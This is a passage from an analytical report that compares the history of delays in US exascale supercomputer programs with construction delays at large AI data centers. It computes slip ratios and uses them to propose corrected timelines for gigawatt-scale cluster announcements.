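| Prometheus (Meta) | 1 gigawatt | May 2026 | November 2026 to July 2027 | 6 to 14 months |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1 gigawatt | July 2026 | November 2026, estimated | About 4 months |

The Atlanta site had 636 megawatts of IT power in late November, or at most about 950 megawatts for the whole facility. It may be smaller than the analysts thought in 2025, in which case it was not delayed.

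A four-month delay is large for a forecast made a few months ahead but modest compared with the length of these projects. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt about 15 and a half months after land clearing began, 30 percent longer than the 12 months xAI projected. At Abilene, builders began clearing land at the end of May 2024. Reaching a gigawatt in July 2026 would have taken about 26 months, but it took about 29, roughly 12 percent longer. Frontier's delivery overran by the same proportion, taking three months longer than the planned 26.

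New Carlisle did not catch up after its first delay. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to reach about 820,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its capacity) on June 21, less than two weeks later. It reached that capacity on October 19, four months late, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026).

Some forecasts were close, such as the November 2025 estimate that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It had 1.475 million by the end of November. A forecast that names only a year is more likely to be right despite a delay of a few months, as the DOE found with Frontier's 2021 delivery date.

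### Company claims

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would be upgraded to 1.5 gigawatts in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling.

The company's later filing for a stock market listing is consistent with the satellite images. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) identifies the filing's first cluster, about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors at 210 megawatts, as what was running in October 2025. A second cluster of similar size was not operational until April 2026. The site therefore had about a quarter of a gigawatt of IT power when Musk made his claim. It passed a gigawatt of facility power about five months later. If he meant IT power, the 1.5 gigawatts he promised for April 2026 should arrive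 in February 2027.

xAI really does build fast. xAI's *Our gigafactory* recalls that the company was told its first Colossus cluster would take 24 months and finished it in four. It also claims to have doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. By the satellite record, 168 days passed between the first 100,000 H100-equivalents, in September 2024, and the first 200,000, in February 2025. xAI may have started its count when work on the second half began.

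Meta promised in July 2025 to bring Prometheus online in 2026 as a 1-gigawatt cluster, according to Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi-billion-dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center*. The site had an estimated 676 megawatts of IT power at the end of November 2026. Assuming generous overheads, that is about a gigawatt of facility power, so Meta could claim to have kept its promise. If Meta meant a gigawatt of IT power, it will miss the date by about a year and a half.

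### Buildings that only looked finished

Satellite analysts also tend to date milestones too early. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the largest AI site in the world, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents on May 28. By October it had cut its May figure to 419,000. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) now dates 770,000 to the end of November, six months later than the original date for a similar figure, which Epoch AI had recorded as an observation.

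The buildings at Prometheus include rows of large weatherproof tents that looked complete from above in May. An infrared drone video from August 31 showed heat coming from the roof vents of only four of the six southern tents. The gas turbines next to them were running at about 69 percent of capacity, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating.

On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight buildings at the Abilene site were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts was running there, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records the correction, which moved the estimated start date for the next two buildings from April to late May and for the last two from July to November.

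The November date is partly a guess. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, and gave no date for the others. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) assumes that Building 8 would need seven months from the stage it had reached in March, because Building 3 took that long. Abilene's four-month delay could therefore grow.

In each of these errors, the analysts counted buildings as working before they were. Part of each slip in the table may reflect a forecast that was too early rather than a builder falling behind.

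### Full capacity

The first phase of a site can open on time while the rest is delayed by a year. The next table lists each site's capacity in late November 2026 and its planned size.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Planned IT power (megawatts) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,531 | Early 2027 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,925 | 2028 |
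| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 824 | November 2026, estimated |
| Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,022 | Mid-2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Under 636 | About 450,000 in April | 2,263 | 2028 |

Abilene is the only one of the five that may be complete. Fairwater Wisconsin opened its first phase about a month late, but its expected completion has been delayed by about eight months, from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Prometheus has a longer delay. In June 2026 the analysts expected it to reach a million H100-equivalents that October, and they now expect it to come close to that in July 2027.

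In September 2026, the first phase of Hyperion, Meta's much larger project in Louisiana, was still forecast for January 2028, the same date as in November 2025. This is weak evidence that the project will finish on time, because the site has no working chips yet and most opportunities for delay are still ahead.

The same is true of most of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building program. In April 2026 it had seven American sites with more than nine gigawatts of planned facility power, and only Abilene was operating. Five of the other six had the same projected completion date, the fourth quarter of 2028, which suggests a program target more than five separate construction schedules.

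### Electricity caused more delay than chips

Aurora was late because Intel could not make its GPU on time, and no other chip could replace it. At the large AI sites, the chips have more often been ready before the electricity supply.

Prometheus is again the clearest case. All twelve of its northern tents looked complete in August 2026, but none could run until a gas power plant next to them started. Six should have had power by the end of November. The other six depend on a third plant not due until the third quarter of 2028, so they may stand empty for almost two years.

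A wait for more power also ended OpenAI's plan to expand the Abilene data center from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* reports that the extra electricity was at least a year away. OpenAI chose to put Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips in a different data center.

Many builders avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing their own gas turbines, but turbines have become scarce too. Morales writes in *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* that jet engines ordered in 2025 for use as generators are due for delivery between 2028 and 2030. Turbines also need air pollution permits. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

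A Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how a permit can hold up everything else. Its public schedule had operations starting in the fourth quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace what happened:

- The developers proposed two on-site gas plants, each just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would count as a major source of pollution. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.
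- In March 2026 the state postponed its decision to July and ordered a public hearing, after receiving about 7,155 comments.
- In April Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. Fuel cells still need gas, and the gas was to come through a new pipeline.
- The state land office had already refused the pipeline a route across state land. In May the federal energy regulator opened a full review that could not finish before the pipeline's contract date in August.

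Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029, while Epoch AI's November ranking gives 2028 as the completion date for the whole site. Both groups study the same permits and satellite images, yet they disagree by at least a year about a site already under construction.

Problems with chips have caused some delays. Core Scientific, which builds data centers for the cloud company CoreWeave, had planned to begin delivering capacity by mid-2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Core Scientific blamed the delay on permits and on having to redesign its infrastructure after trouble with Nvidia's GB200, a system built on Blackwell chips. Weather and construction problems delayed the project again later that year.

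But the large sites mostly received their Blackwell chips in time to use them. Oracle began delivering GB200 racks to Abilene in June 2025, and the first building was operational about three months later. *xAI's Colossus 2*, from SemiAnalysis, counted 119 chillers at that site on August 22, 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, and the first 110,000 GB200 processors were running there by October 19.

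A late AI chip also disrupts a project less than a late Aurora GPU. Nvidia sells each generation to many customers and continues to sell the one before, so an owner who cannot get Rubin chips can install Blackwell chips instead, with less computing power. In October 2026 the analysts cut their projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents, though the site's listed power capacity did not change. They now expect about 197,000 Rubin chips there instead of 325,000, along with 202,000 of the older B300. A forecast in H100-equivalents can therefore be wrong even when the building opens on time.

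### The Department of Energy's AI machines

The DOE, which bought Frontier and Aurora, now also buys AI machines, so the timelines of the two kinds of project can be compared for the same buyer. In October 2025 it announced that Lux, an AI system with AMD chips, would be deployed at Oak Ridge in early 2026. Lux appeared on the TOP500 list in November 2026, 13 months after the announcement. Frontier took 36 months from its contract to its first exascale result.

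The listing doesn't show whether Lux was late, because an HPL score can come months after deployment, as it did at Frontier. It does show how much faster the DOE can get a machine when it orders chips that the supplier already sells. Discovery, Frontier's successor at Oak Ridge, is due for delivery in 2028 and is more comparable to the exascale contracts, because the DOE ordered it before AMD had finished its chips.

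### Growth in the largest site

Cluster sizes have grown quickly despite the delays. The performance of the leading AI supercomputer doubled about every nine months from 2019 to 2025. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis. By comparison, the total speed of the TOP500 list has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2013.

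The June analysis included the Prometheus figure that later proved too high, but the growth rate it reported has held up. The record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents at the first Colossus in September 2024 to 1.475 million at Colossus 2 in late November 2026. That is nearly a 15-fold increase in 27 months, or a doubling every 6.9 months.

Electricity use has grown more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Its first record was 237 megawatts, at a Google site in Nebraska in August 2024. From that record to Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts in November 2026, the doubling time is nearly 12 months. The difference is unsurprising given the uncertainty in each estimate.

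The record can keep rising when individual sites are late because several companies are competing for it. New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus each held first place at some point in the analysts' count. This competition protects the field as a whole from a delay at one site, much as ordering Frontier and Aurora together protected the DOE, but it doesn't protect a company waiting for a particular site.

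Known construction projects will not sustain the growth in power on their own. If the power of the largest site continues to double every ten months, it will exceed four gigawatts of IT power by May 2028. The largest site that analysts expect by then is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.263 gigawatts. Somebody could still start a bigger site, so growth will not necessarily slow. But builders have taken between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, so a new project would have to match the fastest of them and then expand to more than four gigawatts by May 2028.

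### Counts of delayed capacity

Several firms have tried to measure delays across the whole industry, and the best-known count comes from Sightline Climate, an energy research firm. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports that Sightline found 140 projects due in 2026, with 16 gigawatts of demand, and expected 30 to 50 percent of them to run late or never open.

Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026) reports Sightline's reasoning that a quarter of the projects had not disclosed a power source and only 5 gigawatts was under construction. A large data center typically needs more than a year to get power after it has its permits, so a project that had not broken ground by February was unlikely to open in 2026.

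Sightline also found that 26 percent of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, which is stronger evidence than a forecast. About three-quarters of the projects therefore opened in the promised year, although a project could slip from January to December 2025 without counting as late. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Sightline's database had only nine canceled projects.

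Press reports soon turned the 2026 forecast into a claim that half of the year's American capacity was delayed or canceled. Knuhtsen and colleagues reject that claim, arguing that Sightline tracks mainly large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to slip, and that just two of the biggest cloud companies have more than 5 gigawatts under construction for their own use. Their forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 had changed in six months by about 1 percent for the cloud companies' own buildings and by less than 5 percent for rented ones.

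Their firm sells this forecast to investors, so they had a commercial reason to attack a rival's. One of their comparisons is also weak, because Sightline's 5 gigawatts covered only projects due in 2026, and they do not make clear whether their larger figure has the same limit. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) puts capacity under construction worldwide at more than 23 gigawatts, but that total includes sites due in later years, so it cannot settle the matter either.

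The two sides partly measure different things. Knuhtsen and colleagues discount unrealistic announcements before forecasting, so a developer missing an impossible date does not change their total. Sightline starts from the announced date, so its count is more useful for judging whether to believe an announcement. The stable forecast from Knuhtsen and colleagues is probably the better guide to how much computing power will exist at the end of the year.

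Satellite counts do not rely on what developers disclose. Morales reports that one analytics group saw signs of possible delay at 40 percent of AI data center construction sites, and that companies denied any problem with their schedules. The analysts' experience at Prometheus suggests that satellite images can mislead, though there they made the site look more advanced than it was.

### Developers without a record

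The length of the delay depends a lot on the builder. DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States, started a campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius in 2025. In March it promised 25 megawatts by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues date the first 25 megawatts to about October and the full 50 to January or February 2026. Late deliveries added two months, and installing the power and cooling equipment then took much longer than putting up the building.

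DataOne aimed to finish the 50-megawatt building in four months, but it took 10 or 11. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider this very fast by industry standards. The problem was the original schedule, which hardly any builder could have met.

Other projects had even less in place. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus whose first 300 megawatts would open in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a customer. Like these dates, the 2018 target for exascale was made public before anyone had paid for a machine.

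### Sites missing from the record

The table of six sites leaves out projects like Data City because Epoch AI adds a planned site only after construction has started and only if it has a significant chance of completion. The six were also among the largest and best funded in the country, and each was well advanced when the forecasts appeared. A slip of one to four months is therefore a fair expectation for similar sites, but it would be far too optimistic for a new announcement from an unknown developer.

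Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, across 86 sites. Most of these sites are in the United States, and small sites are hard to find. Estimates for Chinese sites can also change sharply. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising its chip count.

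Projects can also drop out of the data without being counted as failures. When OpenAI gave up its expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took over the neighboring 900-megawatt site. OpenAI moved its capacity to other locations, where it will count towards new projects with new dates. The original 2.1-gigawatt plan is not listed as late, and Abilene's delay is measured against the smaller 1.2-gigawatt plan.

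## What correction do the exascale slips justify for AI cluster projections?

Builders that had secured chips, power and permits have mostly finished late by a tenth to a third of the time they allowed. Unfunded goals have usually slipped by a third to nine-tenths of the planned time, and many unfunded AI projects will never open. A one-gigawatt AI cluster announced in December 2026 for December 2028 should therefore open between its promised date and July 2029 if the builder has everything it needs. If the date is only a goal, a fair range is mid-2029 to early 2032, with less than even odds that anyone builds it. The exascale record supports these figures only in part, because much of what delayed the DOE's machines does not affect AI companies.

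### The slip ratio of each promise

The slip ratio is the slip divided by the time from the promise to the promised date. A machine that arrives on time has a ratio of 0, one that takes twice as long as promised has a ratio of 1, and an early one has a negative ratio. In April 2015, Intel and the DOE promised to deliver Aurora by the end of 2018, 44 months later. Most of its blades had arrived by May 2023, 53 months late, so the ratio is 53/44, or 1.2. If the slip is measured to Aurora's first exaflop/s, in May 2024, the ratio is about 1.5.

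Many of the promises named only a year. For these, the table uses the middle of the year for aspirations and the end of the year for plans and contracts, because a supplier that delivers in December has kept its promise.

| Promise | Made | Due | Reached | Kind of date | Chip at the time | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's question | 2007 | 2015 | May 2022 | Study question | None chosen | 0.9 |
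| DOE laboratories' draft plan | Spring 2010 | 2018 | May 2022 | Aspiration | None chosen | 0.5 |
| DOE working date | April 2013 | About 2020 | May 2022 | Aspiration | None chosen | 0.3 |
| DOE report to Congress | June 2013 | 2022 | May 2022 | Aspiration | None chosen | 0 |
| EuroHPC's hope | 2018 | 2022 or 2023 | November 2025 | Aspiration | None chosen | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| First cabinets | November 2014 | Fiscal year 2023 | September 2021 | Draft plan | None chosen | About −0.2 |
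| Two machines delivered | 2016 | 2023 | October 2021 and May 2023 | Project plan | None chosen | 0 or less |
| First machine delivered | March 2017 | 2021 | October 2021 | Project plan | None chosen | 0 |
| El Capitan | March 2017 | August 2023 (inferred) | November 2024 | Project plan | None chosen | 0.2 |
| Aurora delivered | April 2015 | End of 2018 | May 2023 | Contract | Intel, unfinished process | 1.2 |
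| Aurora delivered, new plan | September 2017 | Early 2021 | May 2023 | Contract under revision | Intel, unfinished process | 0.6 |
| Aurora at an exaflop/s | March 2019 | 2021 | May 2024 | Contract | Intel, unfinished process | 0.9 |
| Frontier delivered | May 2019 | 2021 | October 2021 | Contract | AMD, outside factory | 0 |
| Frontier delivered, Oak Ridge's schedule | About May 2019 | July 2021 | October 2021 | Working schedule | AMD, outside factory | 0.1 |

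Counting DARPA's date from the 2008 report instead of the 2007 question gives a ratio of about 1.0. With either starting point, the ratio mostly measures how ambitious the question was. Kogge wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that DARPA's date allowed half the time that the previous thousandfold advance, from teraflops to petaflops, had taken.

The ratio also depends on which event is measured. Frontier's contract has a ratio of 0 for delivery, but about 0.2 for its debut as the world's fastest computer, which the DOE had also expected in 2021. Messina and Lee also listed "important applications running at exascale in 2021" among the planned results of the Exascale Computing Project, but no American machine could run them at that speed until May 2022.

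### Commitment or an unfinished chip?

Commitment did not decide how late a machine was. Contracts have some of the lowest ratios and some of the highest. Frontier's are 0 and 0.1, while Aurora's range from 0.6 to 1.2, as high as or higher than the ratios for most aspirational targets.

Chip readiness explains that gap better. Intel promised Aurora three times, each time relying on a manufacturing process it had not finished, and nobody else could supply the chip. Frontier also had a new GPU and a new network, so novelty alone did not cause long delays. AMD designed Frontier's chips for an outside factory that served many customers, and did not have to develop a manufacturing process at the same time.

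The first contract's ratio of 1.2 overstates Intel's failure, because the DOE chose in 2017 to replace its order with one for a much larger machine. The ratio falls to about 0.3 if we count only the delay of about a year that Intel's 10nm process would have caused. But the ratios of 0.6 and 0.9 come from promises for the larger machine, so the DOE's change of order doesn't explain them.

Commitment still matters for unfunded goals. DARPA's question had a ratio of 0.9, and the DOE's later aspirations had ratios of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, in the order officials or advisers stated them. Part of that improvement is arithmetic, because all four refer to the same event and the later goals named later dates. The rest came from planners learning how much power the chips would use and how slowly Congress would provide the money.

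When judging a promised date, a forecaster should therefore ask whether anyone has paid for the machine and whether it depends on something unfinished that has no substitute. Aurora depended on an unfinished chip, but for AI clusters the unfinished part is more often a power supply.

### AI sites on the same scale

AI projects with funding and a site have ratios close to Frontier's. The ratio for reaching a gigawatt is about 0.1 at Abilene and 0.3 at Colossus 2. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that building permits allowed 12 months for Abilene's third and fourth buildings, from March 2025 to March 2026. Epoch AI's estimated start date for them is late May 2026, which gives a ratio of 0.2, but Cleanview wrote in June that they were still not online.

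Other projects did far worse. DataOne's first building in New Jersey has a ratio of at least 1.5, and Stargate's New Mexico site will have a ratio of about 2 if its first power comes in 2029.

Meta's Prometheus could be on time or very late, depending on what Meta meant by the gigawatt it promised for 2026. Its ratio is 0 if Meta meant the power of the whole facility, and about 1 if it meant the power of the computing hardware alone.

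A small delay can produce a high ratio when the promised time is very short. Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 that New Carlisle would pass a gigawatt two months later, so a two-month error was enough for a ratio of 1. Waiting for a permit or a late transformer takes about as long whether the owner allowed one year or three. So the correction for an AI cluster should never be much less than a few months, even when the date is near.

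### Which causes apply to AI clusters?

| Cause | Effect on exascale machines | Effect on AI clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Power cap | Ruled out an enlarged Summit in 2018 | Much weaker so far |
| Public funding | At most four-fifths of the delay between the 2010 and 2014 plans | Weaker for rich companies, similar for newcomers |
| New chip on a new process | Main cause of Aurora's delay | Weaker for buyers of standard chips |
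| Parts shortages | About three months at Frontier | Stronger |
| Installation and tuning | 7 to 12 months before the first exaflop/s | Weaker, unless one job needs the whole cluster |
| Grid connections and permits | Little effect | Much stronger |

The DOE chose its 20-megawatt limit because of cost, and AI companies have chosen to use far more power. Colossus 2 has about 60 times as much for its computing hardware alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the power of the leading AI machine doubled every year, while its performance per watt grew 34 percent a year. At the top of the TOP500 list, performance per watt grew almost as fast between 2013 and 2026, at 28 percent a year, but power grew only 7 percent a year. The gap between the two kinds of machine therefore comes almost entirely from AI companies' willingness to use more electricity.

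A 2011 white paper excerpted by insideHPC considered building an exascale machine by "brute force", with 500 megawatts to a gigawatt of power and rooms the size of tens of football fields. It expressed doubt that this would work, because large machines are hard to use efficiently and break down often. AI companies now build on that scale, but they rarely need every chip at a site to finish one calculation together.

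Power supply may still limit AI clusters, as funding limited the DOE's exascale machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if the trends continue, the leading machine will need 9 gigawatts in June 2030 and cost $200 billion, and notes that no existing industrial facility uses that much power.

A company using private capital can approve a cluster without waiting for a yearly vote in Congress. Industry's share of the AI computing power in Epoch AI's dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. In June, however, it had calculated that the combined capital spending of five large technology companies would soon exceed the cash from their operations.

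Smaller builders depend more on lenders. *Disruptions to US AI Data Center Construction Grow* (Jung, 2026) reports that shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 23.6 percent in one week of October and that some of its bonds were trading at distressed prices. Anthropic may be able to end a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale cannot finance its West Virginia site or misses the delivery deadline. Funding problems can therefore delay an AI cluster, as they delayed exascale machines, but the risk varies by builder and can appear within weeks.

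Nvidia releases a new chip generation every year, so an owner whose new chips are late can install the previous generation and accept lower performance. Argonne could not do this with Aurora. Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids by more than a third when it reduced the number of Rubin chips it expected there. The largest site at any given time has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, so that shortfall equals four to five months of progress, even if the building opens on time.

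There are two exceptions. A company relying on its own new chip, with no earlier version to fall back on, would be in a position more like Argonne's. And because so many owners buy from Nvidia, a fault in one generation of its hardware can delay many sites at once, as happened on a small scale with the GB200 redesign. The DOE bought from two chip designers partly to avoid that risk.

When new chips come out often, owners are also tempted to change their orders, as the DOE did with Aurora in 2017. OpenAI gave up its Abilene expansion partly because it wanted newer chips at another site.

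Shortages are a larger problem for AI clusters than they were for Frontier. HPE could track down Frontier's missing parts within months, but Cleanview reports lead times of up to seven years for the most efficient gas turbines, and the three largest manufacturers did not plan to expand production much. TechSpot names power and electrical equipment as the main constraints on projects due in 2026.

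Developers have responded with substitutes. For the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines that together generate 2.58 gigawatts. The engines shorten the wait, but the builder must install and maintain all of them.

Memory shortages have so far hurt other buyers more than AI companies. In TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*, Ben Yeh of the research firm Omdia says AI data centers are leaving less memory and storage for consumer products. He estimates that since early 2025 the cost of memory has risen about fivefold and the cost of storage about threefold. AI companies can usually outbid phone makers, so the shortage is more likely to raise the price of a cluster than to prevent its construction. The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026) summarises a warning by the Bloomberg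 columnist Chris Bryant that companies could instead end up with more chips than working buildings to put them in.

Frontier was of little use until all 74 cabinets could work together, whereas OpenAI could use Abilene's first two buildings while six others were unfinished. Each building holds about 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Epoch AI. Builders can also repeat a design that works. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on 138 American projects, reports that construction times have fallen by five months for projects that break ground.

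SynMax also produced the satellite study that found possible delays of more than three months at 40 percent of sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The two findings are compatible if developers have shortened their promised schedules even more than their building times. But SynMax sells forecasts of completion dates, so it benefits from both findings.

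Building more clusters has not removed the problems that come with size. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faults in power and cooling equipment. The site's third and fourth buildings took longer than the first two, which Crusoe finished in 12 months. A company that promises a training run on a whole cluster, rather than installed capacity, would need something like the 7 to 12 months that Frontier and Aurora spent on tuning.

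**Grid connections.** The wait for electricity has no close equivalent in the exascale record. Oak Ridge installed 40 megawatts of power and cooling for Frontier before the cabinets arrived, but a gigawatt site needs 25 times as much. Fortune (2025) attributes the power shortage to aging equipment, permits and slow construction of transmission lines. According to Cleanview, the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to up to seven, and Ohio's largest utility stopped taking requests.

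Building a private power plant does not always save time. New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March 2026 on grid power, before Abilene, which has gas turbines. Crusoe's chief executive said his company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without chips.

The analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the midterm elections (cited in Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Public decisions can therefore still delay a privately funded cluster, through permits and utility rules rather than budgets.

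### The arguments for and against the precedent

Few writers seem to have compared exascale delays directly with AI clusters. The nearest arguments concern parts of the comparison.

The exascale precedent is useful mainly because the AI record is short. The AI forecasts with clear results were made when the sites were already well advanced, and most planned capacity is not due until 2027 or 2028. Exascale promises were made two to eight years ahead, and their results are all known. The exascale record also includes a growth trend that broke when the owners of the largest machines stopped increasing their power use quickly. AI clusters depend even more on rising power, so they are more exposed to a similar break.

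Knuhtsen and colleagues make a similar argument about new projects, although they reject the idea that the whole industry is running late. They warn that a developer can take more than four years from buying land to delivering a data center, so an unknown company promising one within a year deserves little trust. Epoch AI also thinks future sites are more likely to be delayed than to finish early.

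The best reason to reject the exascale precedent is that the causes of delay differ so much. The DOE might have had an exaflop/s in 2018 without the power cap, and the program could have started earlier if it had not had to wait for public money. Neither constraint applies to a company such as Microsoft, and the one exascale machine with a ready chip supply and a signed contract was only about three months late. On this view, the long exascale delay mostly resulted from American government decisions, and analysts would do better to study AI sites directly.

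Lockwood (2026) questions the milestone itself, arguing in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that extremely large single machines are not worth building for AI. He supported the training of a very large model on a Microsoft cluster, and says that the model OpenAI trained with the full capability of its new supercomputer was not very good for the money. If he is right, companies may abandon a target for one giant cluster without falling behind, because they can spread the work across several sites. An AI company can also use nine-tenths of a planned cluster and lose only a tenth of its capacity, whereas an exascale machine that stopped at 0.9 exaflop/s would have missed its goal.

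Lockwood's evidence comes from one company and one generation of models, and companies have kept building larger sites since. His argument works better as a case against treating a single training run as the goal than as a case against expecting gigawatt sites, because those sites also serve users.

The objection about causes is convincing for sites that have chips, permits and power. The AI record is the better guide for those sites, and Frontier's small slip is consistent with it. The exascale precedent is more useful for dates announced before a site has them, since the DOE's 2018 goal failed in much the same way as the least realistic data center announcements.

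### A gigawatt announced for 2028

Suppose a company announces in December 2026 that it will open a one-gigawatt cluster in December 2028, a lead time of 24 months. Opening means that the chips are installed and have power, and the gigawatt covers the whole facility.

The calculation for projects with contracted chips and power assumes that the chips are already in production, that construction can start at once, and that the power supply has its permits. A signed supply agreement is not enough to meet the last condition. The New Mexico project had an agreement for gas by August 2026, but the pipeline had no approved route.

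1. Frontier and Abilene had ratios of 0.1, and Colossus 2 had 0.3.
2. Multiplying 24 months by 0.1 and 0.3 gives a delay of about 2 to 7 months, which means February to July 2029.
3. Some builders finish almost on time, as Microsoft did with the first phase in Wisconsin, so the range should begin at December 2028.
4. A serious failure remains possible. Among the five AI sites with clear results and the DOE's three exascale machines, Prometheus and Aurora had long delays, or two in eight. El Capitan would make it three if its inferred date is right.

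The range is therefore December 2028 to July 2029, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of a later date. If the project had the same ratio as Aurora's 2017 plan (0.6), it would open in February 2030.

If the date is only an ambition, the company has not yet secured land, power or financing, and the calculation needs a second method as a check.

1. DARPA's question and the two aspirations that the DOE missed had ratios of 0.3 to 0.9. Applied to 24 months, these give a delay of 7 to 22 months, or July 2029 to October 2030.
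2. The ratios come from promises of seven or eight years, and shorter ones may do worse. Building up the time from its parts avoids that problem. Assume 6 to 18 months to secure the site, power and money, then between 1.3 years, as at Colossus 2, and the 3.6 years that Epoch AI gives as its longest time from construction to a gigawatt.
3. The sum is 1.8 to 5.1 years, or autumn 2028 to early 2032, with a midpoint in the spring of 2030.
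4. The fastest case needs both the quickest preparation and the quickest construction, so July 2029 is a better starting point. The upper end stays at early 2032.

These dates apply only if the project isn't abandoned. The Week reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data center capacity may be built in the near term, including projects with firm contracts. In Texas, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 410 gigawatts of requests for large grid connections in April 2026, mostly from data centers, and judged that 311 gigawatts of this demand was not real. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 387 projects announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 had not begun construction. A plan with no firm commitments behind it therefore has less than an even chance of becoming a working cluster, though nobody has tracked enough such plans for long enough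 to measure the rate.

| | Chips and power secured | Ambition only |
|---|---|---|
| Promised date | December 2028 | December 2028 |
| Corrected range | December 2028 to July 2029 | July 2029 to early 2032 |
| Main risk | About one in four of a longer delay | Less than even odds of being built |

The 6 to 18 months of preparation is an assumption, and it would be too short where the grid connection alone takes seven years. If the company meant a gigawatt of computing hardware, the facility would need 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts, and the projected date should be later still. Axios reports Sightline's finding that developers who signed power and equipment contracts early were bringing capacity online quickly. This is a reason to move a project from the second column to the first when its contracts appear, and to recalculate the date from that day.

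### Correcting a trend instead of a site

Projections of the largest AI cluster often extend a growth curve, as exascale forecasts did. Those forecasts were two to four years early, and the best-known one was off by about 0.3 years for each year it looked ahead. The same ratio would delay the 9-gigawatt machine projected for June 2030 by about a year and a half, to early 2032. This correction is rough because the TOP500's growth slowed for reasons that only partly apply to AI clusters.

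Known construction projects give a better estimate. Epoch AI's June 2026 trend line reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents in September 2027, but the next site it expects to have that much, Meta's Hyperion, is due in January 2028, more than three months later. The first forecast of Hyperion's date came 26 months before that date. If Hyperion also slips by a tenth to a third of that interval, the record will be about six months to a year behind the trend. Another company could still build a larger site first.

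Uncertainty about the growth rate is at least as large as these delays. Epoch AI estimated 3.3-fold growth a year, but when it varied the data within their likely errors, most results lay between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. A tenfold increase would take 1.9 years at 3.3-fold growth, 2.8 years at 2.3-fold and 1.4 years at 5.1-fold. Epoch's dates for individual record-holding sites are uncertain by about three months either way, so outsiders cannot reliably check a correction smaller than that.

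### How few cases there are

The table's 14 rows cover only four machines. Three rows concern Aurora, and most of the others measure delay against Frontier. Removing Frontier would raise the 2010 plan's ratio from 0.5 to 0.7, because Aurora would then have been the first public American machine to reach an exaflop/s. Removing Aurora would leave no contract with a ratio above 0.2. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan also shared a buyer, a network design and HPE as a supplier, so their delays were not independent.

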